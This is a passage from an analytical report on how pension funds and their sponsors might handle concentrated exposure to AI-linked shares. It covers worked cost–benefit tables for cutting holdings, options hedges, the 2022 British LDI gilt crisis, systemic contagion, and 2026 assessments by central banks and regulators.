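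The AI underweight explains only part of the gap. Private equity made up about 22% of the fund and returned 2.9%. If it had matched the benchmark's 13.2%, the fund would have earned about 2.3 percentage points more. Some of that weakness also came from AI, because investors feared it would hurt the software companies in the portfolio. The fund also lost C$12.4 billion on currencies, but the benchmark probably lost on them too.

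CPP Investments CEO John Graham says in *CPP Investments CEO John Graham is not a betting man* (Carmichael, 2026) that the fund may sometimes "let the market run away" because its job is to pay pensions. He does not predict a crash and thinks the market could continue like this for a very long time. His chief investment officer, Ed Cass, concedes in Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *The mission is to pay pensions, says CPP Investments CIO* that a more concentrated portfolio would probably have improved recent results, but would lose more if the market fell.

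Over ten years the fund has beaten its benchmark by 0.7 percentage points a year. The Deep Dive's *Canada’s Retirement Backstop Misses Its Own Benchmark Again* points out that a 2025 change in how the fund measures its success made its past record look better. Pensions have not suffered, since Canadian governments have proposed cutting the basic contribution rate from 9.9% to 9.5% of pay. The fund's latest results, reported in BNN Bloomberg's *CPP Investments posts 0.5% loss for Q2, weighed down by fixed-income losses* (2026), cover a quarter in which losses on bonds outweighed gains on shares. They end in September, so they don't show whether the underweight helped in the autumn slump.

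### Capped and equal-weighted indexes

A capped index limits each company's weight, and an equal-weighted index gives every company the same weight. PME, a Dutch fund that limits each company to 3% of its share portfolio, has much less in technology than the Dutch average. But a cap moves money from the largest companies to all the others, including the next-largest AI companies, so it reduces dependence on Nvidia more than dependence on AI.

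The equal-weighted S&P 500 has lagged the ordinary index in a boom and lost less in a crash. Over 2023 and 2024 it returned about 29%, while the ordinary index returned about 58%. From 2000 to 2002 it lost about 11%, while the ordinary index lost about 38%. S&P launched the equal-weighted index in 2003, so it calculated the 2000 to 2002 figure retroactively, and no fund earned that return. An equal-weighted index also holds more in smaller companies, which can fall harder in a recession.

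### Whether concentration predicts poor returns

Boards often sell because they believe concentrated markets go on to do badly. In October 2024 Goldman Sachs forecast that the S&P 500 would return about 3% a year over the next decade, and said the figure would have been about 7% if its model had ignored concentration. The index returned about 15% in the first year, but one year is too short to test a ten-year forecast. Dimensional, a fund manager that sells funds favouring smaller companies, used American data since 1927 and found that companies beat the market by a wide margin before they joined the ten largest and trailed it slightly over the following decade.

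These findings rest on very little history, since a century of data contains only ten separate ten-year periods. The American market was highly concentrated in both 1932 and 2000, but it rose strongly after 1932 and had a poor decade after 2000. Valuations were also high in 2000, so it is hard to know whether they or the concentration caused the poor returns. One argument against selling is that a fund that avoids the largest companies may miss some of the next top performers. The finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder found that the best-performing 4% of American companies accounted for the whole market's gain over Treasury bills since 1926.

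The evidence shows that a concentrated portfolio can lose more at once, but it is too weak to predict when. How much the sponsor can afford to lose is therefore a better reason to cut the exposure than a forecast is.

### The trade-off for the model fund

Suppose the model fund cuts AI-linked companies from 37% to 27% of its shares and buys other shares instead. It moves $450 million. In the central test AI shares fall by 50% and other shares by 15%:

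saving = $450 million × (50% − 15%) = about $158 million

The yearly cost depends on how AI shares do in the meantime. 赵 reports that Bloomberg's index of AI shares beat the market by 11 percentage points a year over about two years. If that continues:

yearly cost = $450 million × 11% = about $50 million

Dividing the saving by the yearly cost suggests that the cut pays only if the fall comes within about three years.

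This simple sum contains two errors that roughly cancel out. The index beat a market that already includes AI shares, so if these are 37% of the market, they beat the other 63% by 11 ÷ 0.63, or about 17.5 points a year. That raises the first year's cost to $79 million. But if AI shares keep rising before they halve, a fund that kept them also loses more in the fall. The table corrects both errors and assumes that other shares stay flat until the fall.

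| When the fall comes | Result of the cut |
|---|---|
| Immediately | $158 million better |
| After 1 year | $118 million better |
| After 2 years | $72 million better |
| After 3 years | $18 million better |
| After 4 years | $46 million worse |
| After 5 years | $121 million worse |

The 11 points come from a boom, so they are a poor forecast. If AI shares beat the others by only 8 points a year, the cut pays off as long as the fall comes within about seven years. If they only matched the others, the only cost of waiting for the fall would be the trading. But Kari Vatanen of Elo, a Finnish pension insurer with €36 billion, warns that limiting AI exposure could hurt results if AI leads the market for several more years.

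Even if the fall came immediately, the cut would prevent only a small part of the fund's loss, reducing it from 14.3% of assets to 12.8%. The sponsor's extra bill would fall from $135 million a year to about $120 million. Moving $500 million from all shares into bonds would reduce the loss by nearly as much, about $138 million, provided bonds held their value. That move would cost about $20 million a year in lost returns if shares beat bonds by 4 percentage points a year. AustralianSuper has indicated that it will reduce some of its global shares in the second half of 2026, according to JBizNews.

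### Tracking error and giving up early

Tracking error is the standard deviation of the difference between a portfolio's yearly return and its benchmark's. In roughly two years out of three, the portfolio should finish within that distance of the benchmark. CalPERS's *Global Public Equity Annual Program Review* forecasts 0.05 percentage points for its index portfolio and 1.92 for its traditional active managers. If the gap between AI shares and other shares typically varies by 20 points a year, the model fund's cut has a tracking error of:

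10% × 20 points = 2 points

A fund that had tracked its benchmark almost exactly would now deviate from it about as much as an actively managed fund does. In about one year in six, it would trail the benchmark by more than 2 points, or $90 million, through ordinary variation alone.

Boards see that shortfall every quarter but can't see a loss that hasn't happened. New trustees also inherit a losing position they did not choose. In the late 1990s Phillips & Drew, one of Britain's largest pension managers, held a lot of cash and avoided expensive technology shares. It trailed the market for years and lost many clients. Its chief investment officer, Tony Dye, left in early 2000, within weeks of the Nasdaq's peak.

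Amit Goyal and Sunil Wahal studied the decisions of about 3,400 American pension plans and similar investors between 1994 and 2003. The investors typically hired managers who had recently done well, but those managers then earned no more than their benchmarks. Investors who replaced a manager would often have done slightly better by keeping the old one.

On the table's assumptions, reversing the cut after two years would leave the model fund without about $171 million of gains and with its old AI exposure in any later fall. Universal Asset Owners' *CPP Investments to UAO* draws a similar lesson from the Canadian fund, that boards must be ready to defend years of underperformance. A board that doubts it could defend them should make a smaller cut or none.

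### Buying protection with options

A put option gives its owner the right to sell at an agreed price until a set date. Suppose the model fund buys one-year puts on all $4.5 billion of its shares, with an agreed price 20% below today's, and pays 2% of the shares' value for them. The 2% is an assumption, and sellers charge more when investors are nervous.

premium = 2% × $4,500 million = $90 million

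payout in the central test = (28% − 20%) × $4,500 million = about $358 million

The fund comes out $268 million ahead if the tested fall happens that year. If falls of this size happen less than once every four years, the puts cost more than they return. Puts renewed each year at 20% below the latest price would never pay out if the same 28% fall were spread evenly over two and a half years, because that is only about 12% a year.

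Cumbo and McDougall report in *UK. Pensions dump US equities over AI fears* that in late 2025 British schemes with more than £200 billion were moving money from US equities to other regions or adding protection against a fall. CalPERS once bought similar protection through Universa but closed the programme shortly before the pandemic crash of March 2020. Bloomberg reported that CalPERS missed a payout of more than $1 billion. The fund had decided the hedge was too expensive for its size, which may have been a fair judgement with unlucky timing.

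### Limiting one company and slowing private commitments

Adam Gillespie of the consultancy XPS was due to explain in December how AI can create hidden links across asset classes (Tapper, 2026, *Adam Gillespie of XPS on the concentration risk of AI investment*). A fund can deal with the most direct of these links by limiting its total exposure to each company across all assets. Suppose the model fund's board allows 2.5% of assets, or $250 million, to depend on any one company. The fund already has $180 million in Alphabet's shares and $60 million in bonds, buildings and loans that rely on Alphabet, so its other teams can add only $10 million.

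Such a limit costs the fund little because it can usually lend to someone else or buy a building with a different tenant. But a 10% rise in Alphabet's shares would take the fund over the limit even if it made no trades, and selling one company out of an index fund is awkward. The limit should therefore block new private investments and bond purchases without forcing the fund to sell shares.

A fund can also refuse commitments. Monte Tarbox, who declined an AI-heavy private equity fund for New York City, told Bloomberg that he did not want people to ask later why the city had said yes to everything. The cost of refusing is hard to measure because nobody yet knows what the rejected fund will earn, but early backers of Anthropic made very large gains. By Apollo's count, AI took 87% of venture capital money, so a pension fund that avoids AI has little left to choose from in venture capital.

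Refusing new commitments also reduces exposure slowly, because managers can still call money that the fund promised in earlier years. A refusal in 2026 mostly reduces exposure in 2027 and afterwards. Most American public funds were still making new commitments in 2025. They committed $100.9 billion to private equity that year, 24% more than in 2024 (Didymus, 2026, *Public pensions lifted PE commitments 24% last year to $100.9bn*). The Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *Public pensions accelerate reductions in PE allocations amid lackluster returns, illiquidity concerns* (2026) finds that institutions have since cut their allocations by more than expected. The campaign group links the cuts to weak returns and the difficulty of selling, so the cuts are poor evidence of worry about AI.

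### Changing a saver's path to retirement

A 401(k) committee or a British workplace scheme can change how quickly its default fund moves from shares to bonds. The American saver with $400,000, half of it in shares, and two years until retirement loses $56,500 in the central test. With 30% in shares, the loss would be about $34,400. But the saver would give up about $3,200 a year if shares beat bonds by 4 percentage points, and those lost returns would add up over a retirement that may last 30 years.

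Moving savers into bonds faster makes most sense in the last decade of work. British savers 30 years from retirement typically hold 70% to 100% of their money in global shares, but if share prices fall, they can buy more cheaply for years. The type of bond also matters, because many British funds for people near retirement held bonds with very long maturities in 2022 and lost a quarter or more of their value when interest rates rose.

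Standard Life is instead changing which shares it holds. Its £36 billion default-style fund for 2 million members had about 60% of its shares in North America in late 2025 and was moving money towards Britain and Asia. Any money that goes into Taiwanese or Korean chipmakers will still be exposed to AI.

Savers can act without waiting for their scheme. Someone retiring in 2030 can usually choose the 2025 target date fund, which holds a smaller proportion in shares, but should first check both funds' share allocations.

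### Writing the decision down

The record should let a new trustee understand the choice and stick with it. It need not be long, but it should contain:

1. the exposure, with its scope, its date and the way the board measured it;
2. the loss the board tested and the sponsor's written answer on whether it could pay;
3. each response the board considered, with its saving and yearly cost;
4. the choice, the reason for it and the benchmark that will measure it;
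5. how far behind that benchmark the board is prepared to fall, and for how long;
6. the condition for reversing the decision.

In the fifth entry, the model fund might write that trailing by 2 points in a single year, or by 5 points over three years, is an expected cost and no reason to reverse the decision. The sixth matters most for a fund that cuts its AI holdings, because a fund that never sets a price for buying back may avoid the fall and then miss the recovery. The board could agree to return to the index weight once AI shares have fallen to half the price at which the fund sold.

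A board that decides to cut can spread the sales over four quarters, so that the result depends less on one date.

A yearly review is a sensible minimum, and CalPERS already requires one for each asset class. The board should review the decision sooner if AI exposure moves by more than 3 percentage points, if the sponsor's finances weaken or if the fund makes a large private commitment. A review triggered by poor performance alone would reopen the decision when trustees are most tempted to abandon it.

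## What happens if many funds lose at the same time

A board can choose how much AI exposure to accept, but not whether other funds will be selling when it has to sell. In the United States, they may well be. In *The Same Bet, A Thousand Times*, Randazzo ranks more than 250 state and city systems by yearly return and measures the gap between the fund a quarter of the way down the list and the fund three-quarters of the way down. The gap narrowed from an average of 6.6 percentage points in 2001 to 2020 to 4.3 points in 2021 to 2025, and was under two points in 2025.

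One argument is that the funds took on the same risk through different investments. Over 25 years the average plan cut its defensive assets from about a third of the portfolio to a quarter. Some funds put the money into private equity, others into property or hedge funds, but the values of all these increasingly move with the share market.

The choice of years exaggerates the narrowing, since the earlier period includes the 2008–2009 crisis, which spread returns widely, and the later one has no comparable crash. Appraisals of private assets also keep reported returns close together. But the finding fits Markov Processes International's estimate that large funds barely depart from their benchmarks on AI. Most funds would probably lose together in an AI slump. Other investors would suffer too if those losses forced the funds to sell, or made governments and households spend less.

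### Sales to raise cash

If all $6.42 trillion of US public pension assets were invested like the model fund and went through the central test, the funds would have about $200 billion more in bonds than their targets called for. Over the next year they would need about $320 billion for pensions and capital calls, so they would have to find another $120 billion by selling shares or letting their bonds fall below target. Randazzo puts the American share market at about 220% of GDP, or roughly $70 trillion. Forced sales of $120 billion would be less than 0.2% of that.

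To get back to their target mix, the same funds would want to sell about $240 billion of stakes in private funds. By industry counts, buyers of second-hand stakes bought a little over $200 billion in all of 2025. The 20% discount in the model fund's example assumed one seller, and it would surely be larger if hundreds of funds were selling at once. Most funds would keep their stakes and stop making new commitments, which would leave developers of data centres and other projects short of money.

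### Borrowing and the British gilt crisis of 2022

Borrowed money makes forced selling much more dangerous. Many British defined benefit schemes use liability-driven investment (LDI), holding assets that rise and fall with the value of the pensions they owe. Gilts (British government bonds) do this well, but a scheme that put all its money into them would have none left for shares. LDI funds therefore borrow to buy more gilts than the schemes' own money would cover.

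The table shows an invented LDI fund whose gilts have a duration of 20, so they lose about 20% of their value when yields rise by one percentage point.

| Stage | Gilts | Borrowing | Schemes' own money | Gilts ÷ own money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £300 million | £200 million | £100 million | 3 |
| Yields rise one point | £240 million | £200 million | £40 million | 6 |
| Fund sells gilts to get back to 3 | £120 million | £80 million | £40 million | 3 |

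The fund has to sell half its remaining gilts unless the schemes send more cash. If many funds sell at the same time, gilt prices fall further, yields rise again and the funds have to sell more.

This began to happen after 23 September 2022, when the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Yields on 30-year gilts rose by more than a percentage point within days. Some LDI funds pooled the money of many small schemes, whose trustees could not send cash fast enough. Schemes sold shares, corporate bonds and property fund holdings as well as gilts. Starting on 28 September, the Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of gilts over two and a half weeks, and it had sold them all at a profit by January.

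Most schemes were solvent because higher yields had cut the value of their liabilities by more than their assets had fallen, but they still had to produce cash within days. The Bank of England's July 2026 report compares the 2022 episode with the spring of 2026, when hedge funds sold roughly twice as many gilts as insurers and pension funds had sold before the 2022 rescue. The market coped with the 2026 sales, which took a month, whereas the 2022 sales came within a week. Non-bank investors faced margin calls on interest rate derivatives of about £13 billion in 2022 and about £0.4 billion in the first days of the 2026 episode.

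An AI slump would not normally set off this chain, because interest rates usually fall when shares crash, and LDI funds gain when they do. The danger is a slump that comes with rising yields. According to the July report, markets expect AI to help governments carry their debts by raising growth, so disappointment over AI could also push government bond prices down and yields up. British regulators now expect LDI funds to survive a rise of 2.5 percentage points in yields, so the funds should withstand more than they did in 2022.

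### Lenders that cannot sell

Investors in most private funds have no right to withdraw, which protects the funds from a run. The Bank collected data from 17 large managers and found that 96% of their British private equity investments were in such funds. Just under a quarter of their British private credit was in funds that allow periodic withdrawals.

Such funds in the United States typically cap withdrawals at 5% of the fund each quarter. If investors ask for 15%, each receives a third of what they asked for. An investor who wants $10,000 then has a reason to ask for $30,000 next time, or to ask before needing the money. Several American funds limited withdrawals in early 2026. Their investors are mostly wealthy individuals, but pension funds that own similar loans would also lose money if loan prices fell.

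Private funds are also linked, less visibly, through their banks. Most private funds in the Bank's survey have credit lines secured on their investors' unpaid commitments. These let a manager buy a company with borrowed money and call the investors' money months later. If banks declined to renew the lines in a slump, managers would have to call that money immediately to repay them. Pension funds would then face calls for past purchases within the same few months, on top of the ordinary calls.

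Insurers can usually hold loans until they mature, since few annuity holders can cash in early. But if a loan is downgraded, the insurer must hold more capital against it, and an insurer short of capital stops lending. GRC Report's *Dutch Central Bank Warns Cyber Threats, Private Credit & Geopolitical Conflict* notes that the largest Dutch insurers held more than €16 billion of private credit in 2025, about a third more than four years earlier. A lending pause by insurers like these would hurt borrowers who need to refinance maturing loans, including data-centre owners.

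### Public budgets and household spending

The model fund's sponsor would pay about $135 million a year after the loss in the central test. If every US public plan lost the same 14.3%, the combined loss would be about $920 billion, and repaying it over 20 years would cost governments about $87 billion a year, or nearly 0.3% of GDP. Many plans hold fewer shares than the model fund, so this estimate is towards the high end. Plans phase losses in, so governments would pay little of this at first.

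Tax revenue might fall in the same years. California taxes capital gains as ordinary income, and its revenue from gains and stock options fell by more than half after the dot-com crash. Randazzo points out that Meta, Microsoft, Block and Oracle have recently cut staff, often citing AI as the reason, and that highly paid workers like theirs are concentrated in California, New York, New Jersey and Illinois, the states with the largest pension liabilities. So AI could reduce tax revenue through layoffs if it succeeds, as well as through falling stock prices if it fails. At least half of the states have already lowered their revenue forecasts for 2026. Nearly all states must balance their budgets, so they would have to meet higher pension bills by cutting services or raising taxes during a downturn.

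Randazzo notes elsewhere that governments may also employ fewer people if AI does more of their work. A $135 million bill is 6.75% of a $2 billion payroll but 7.5% of a $1.8 billion payroll.

Households would spend less too. Americans hold about $35 trillion in defined contribution plans and individual retirement accounts. If those accounts fell by 14.1%, as the saver's account did in the central test, they would lose about $4.9 trillion. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek estimate that people spend about 3.2 cents a year less for each dollar of share wealth they lose. On that basis, spending would fall by about $157 billion a year, or half a per cent of GDP. The fall may be smaller for losses in retirement accounts, because young savers can't easily spend the money and may not look at the balance. People close to retirement would probably react more.

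Losses outside retirement accounts would add a great deal to the damage. Gita Gopinath, formerly the second-ranking official at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimated in 2025 that a crash like the one in 2000 would erase over $20 trillion of American household wealth and cut GDP growth by about two percentage points.

### Why pension money can steady a market

A pension fund has long-term obligations, and its members can't withdraw their money in a panic. Most funds outside Britain and the Netherlands borrow little. Funds with fixed allocation targets buy shares after prices fall, and target date funds do the same for savers. American workplace accounts also receive several hundred billion dollars a year from payrolls regardless of market prices, though retirees' withdrawals and transfers offset much of that.

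The record of past crises broadly supports this view, with exceptions that have something in common.

Jacob Bikker, Dirk Broeders and Jan de Dreu studied more than 700 Dutch pension funds from 1999 to 2006, which covers the whole dot-com crash. When shares did worse than other assets, the funds bought enough shares to reverse about 49% of the resulting change in their portfolios, but when shares did better, they reversed only 13%. This helps in a crash but lets exposure build up beforehand. Many British life insurers, by contrast, sold shares as prices fell in 2002 and early 2003 to meet solvency tests, and their regulator relaxed the tests to stop the selling.

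In 2008 Norway's sovereign fund was raising its target for shares from 40% to 60%, and it kept buying through the crash. CalPERS, which had large commitments to private equity and property, sold shares that autumn to raise cash for them. Its allocation to shares fell from about 60% in 2007 to about 44% in 2009, partly because share prices fell, so it had less in shares when the recovery began. Most individual savers did not trade. At Vanguard, about one in six workplace savers did in 2008, and about one in ten in 2020.

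The crash of March 2020 lasted five weeks, too short a time for most boards to change policy, but some funds had to sell assets because of their derivatives. A Bank of England working paper by Robert Czech and colleagues found that when the dollar rose, British insurers and pension funds sold gilts to meet margin calls on contracts that protected them against a fall in the dollar. In the AI correction that the Bank modelled in July 2026, the dollar falls, so the same contracts would bring in cash.

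In the spring of 2026, pension funds, insurers and asset managers bought many of the gilts that hedge funds were selling. These buyers may do less of this in future. Many British defined benefit schemes have closed to new members and need fewer long gilts, and the average maturity of pension and LDI funds' purchases has fallen from around 25 years in 2018 to about 14 in 2026. Hedge funds, which borrow heavily and trade quickly, have taken a larger role in the gilt market.

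The institutions that sold during these crises needed cash or had to meet a solvency rule. Pension funds without such pressures mostly held on or bought. A supervisor worried about contagion should therefore look at funds' borrowing, derivatives and unpaid commitments before the size of their AI holdings.

### What officials concluded in 2026

In July the Bank of England published the most detailed test of an AI slump's wider effects. In its scenario, US shares fall by 45% over six quarters, the extra yield on corporate bonds rises by 3.5 percentage points, and British output ends up 2.2 percentage points lower. The rise in corporate bond yields causes about half of the lost output and the fall in shares about 36%, although discussions of AI risk usually concentrate on shares. The Bank judged that a fall in shares alone would be unlikely to threaten British financial stability directly, and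 that banks had already passed tests at least as severe. But the markets for US and British government bonds keep working well in this scenario, and the Bank said the consequences could be more serious if those markets came under pressure.

By November the Bank of England was more worried. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that hyperscalers would issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, around 8% of all investment-grade corporate issuance. The Bank also estimated that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, many of them future rent, exceeded $4 trillion. It concluded that stress in one part of the system had become more likely to spread to another and that several weak points could fail at once. But it also noted that the autumn's market falls had barely spread from one market to another, even though some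 hedge funds had cut their borrowing, and that the British financial system had been resilient.

In January, the IMF estimated that a moderate fall in AI shares, combined with tighter credit, would reduce global growth by about 0.4 percentage points from a forecast of 3.3%. That would be a slowdown rather than a crisis, but the estimate assumes a smaller fall in share prices than the one after 2000.

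Officials speak more cautiously about private credit because they know less about it. In its May report, the Financial Stability Board proposed to map who lends to whom, study the links between lenders and improve the data. Universal Asset Owners says that regulators call the likely losses "significant but not systemic", without naming them. That judgement would carry more weight if the mapping were finished. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* of May found that euro area institutions have limited direct exposure to American private credit funds, but that the effects on pension funds and insurers could be material if trouble spread to riskier bonds, loans and shares.

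The ECB's warnings grew stronger in the autumn. In a speech on 16 November, its vice-president, Boris Vujčić, named AI and government bond markets as the two risks that had grown most in a year (Colliander, *ECB varnar*, 2026). He thought the AI risk had spread from highly priced shares to record borrowing, opaque financing and competition with governments for capital. In December, the Danish central bank called extensive AI exposures a significant risk that could set off market turmoil (Nationalbanken, *Globale risici understreger behovet for at fastholde robustheden i den finansielle sektor*, 2026).

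The Dutch central bank's November warning, which Gore-Langton reports, was also more about several shocks hitting at once than about the country's small direct exposure. These institutions are concerned about a slump that coincides with trouble in government bonds or private credit, and both markets were already under strain in 2026. None of them has said that losses on pension funds' AI holdings alone would bring down the financial system.

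### What supervisors could do

A common report of AI exposure would show which funds hold the most, but definitions of an AI company differ. The Bank of England counted AI companies as about half of the S&P 500 in June, while Goldman Sachs put them at 40%. The rule should therefore require funds to file complete lists of holdings and have the supervisor apply one definition to them all. European rules already require larger pension funds to report holdings item by item, so the added cost there would be modest. American state plans have no federal supervisor, and their public filings on Form 13F cover only listed shares. Congress or the states would have to require the fuller reports, and small plans would need help paying for them.

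Joint stress tests can show whether many institutions plan to sell the same assets to the same buyers, which a fund's own test leaves out. Each institution works out how it would respond to a shock, and the supervisor adds up the responses. The Bank of England is running one for private markets with 46 institutions, The Pensions Regulator and other authorities. It began in December 2025 and should produce a final report in the first half of 2027, so a test like this takes about eighteen months, which is too slow to respond to a fast-moving market. The current test mainly covers private equity and loans to British companies. It leaves out venture capital, commercial property and infrastructure, through which most private money reaches AI, and the next exercise should include them.

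Disclosing private loans would let pension funds and supervisors see who ultimately pays the rent on a data centre. American insurers already file lists of every bond they own with state regulators, which shows that such reporting is practical. Borrowers would object, because some choose private loans to keep their finances confidential, and a few would pay more or borrow elsewhere. Supervisors could reduce these problems by collecting the loan information privately and publishing only totals.

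Larger cash buffers deal directly with forced selling. In the LDI example, the fund would lose £150 million if yields rose 2.5 points, more than the £100 million the schemes put in. To survive that, they would have to put in £150 million for the same £300 million of gilts. If the extra £50 million would have earned 4 percentage points more a year in shares, holding it as a buffer costs £2 million a year.

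The Bank of England has also created a facility that can lend cash to pension funds, LDI funds and insurers against gilts in an emergency. Funds might keep smaller buffers because it exists, and a fund whose spare assets are data-centre loans couldn't use it to borrow against them.

### Whether taxpayers would pay

Workers in American public plans would mostly still get their pensions if many funds lost money at once, since state and local governments owe the pensions and many state constitutions protect them. But pensions can still be cut when a city goes bankrupt. During its bankruptcy, Detroit cut most retired city workers' pensions by 4.5% in 2014 and ended their cost-of-living increases, while police and firefighters kept their full basic pension.

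Private employers are responsible for their own plans, and if a plan fails, the PBGC pays its benefits up to set limits. Premiums and the failed plans' assets fund these payments, and the PBGC's fund for single-employer plans had a surplus of more than $50 billion in 2024. Congress has also been willing to use taxpayers' money. In 2021 it voted to rescue failing plans run jointly by unions and groups of employers, and the PBGC has since paid or promised them over $70 billion.

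Nobody has promised to make up losses in 401(k) accounts or British defined contribution schemes. Savers in these plans would benefit only indirectly, from lower interest rates or general support for the economy, as in 2020.

Such support costs more when governments are already paying high interest rates on large debts. The Dutch central bank warned in November that governments have less money to spare for a new crisis than they had during the pandemic. Members of defined benefit plans would still have a legal claim on their sponsor, but savers who depend on discretionary help can be less sure of getting it.
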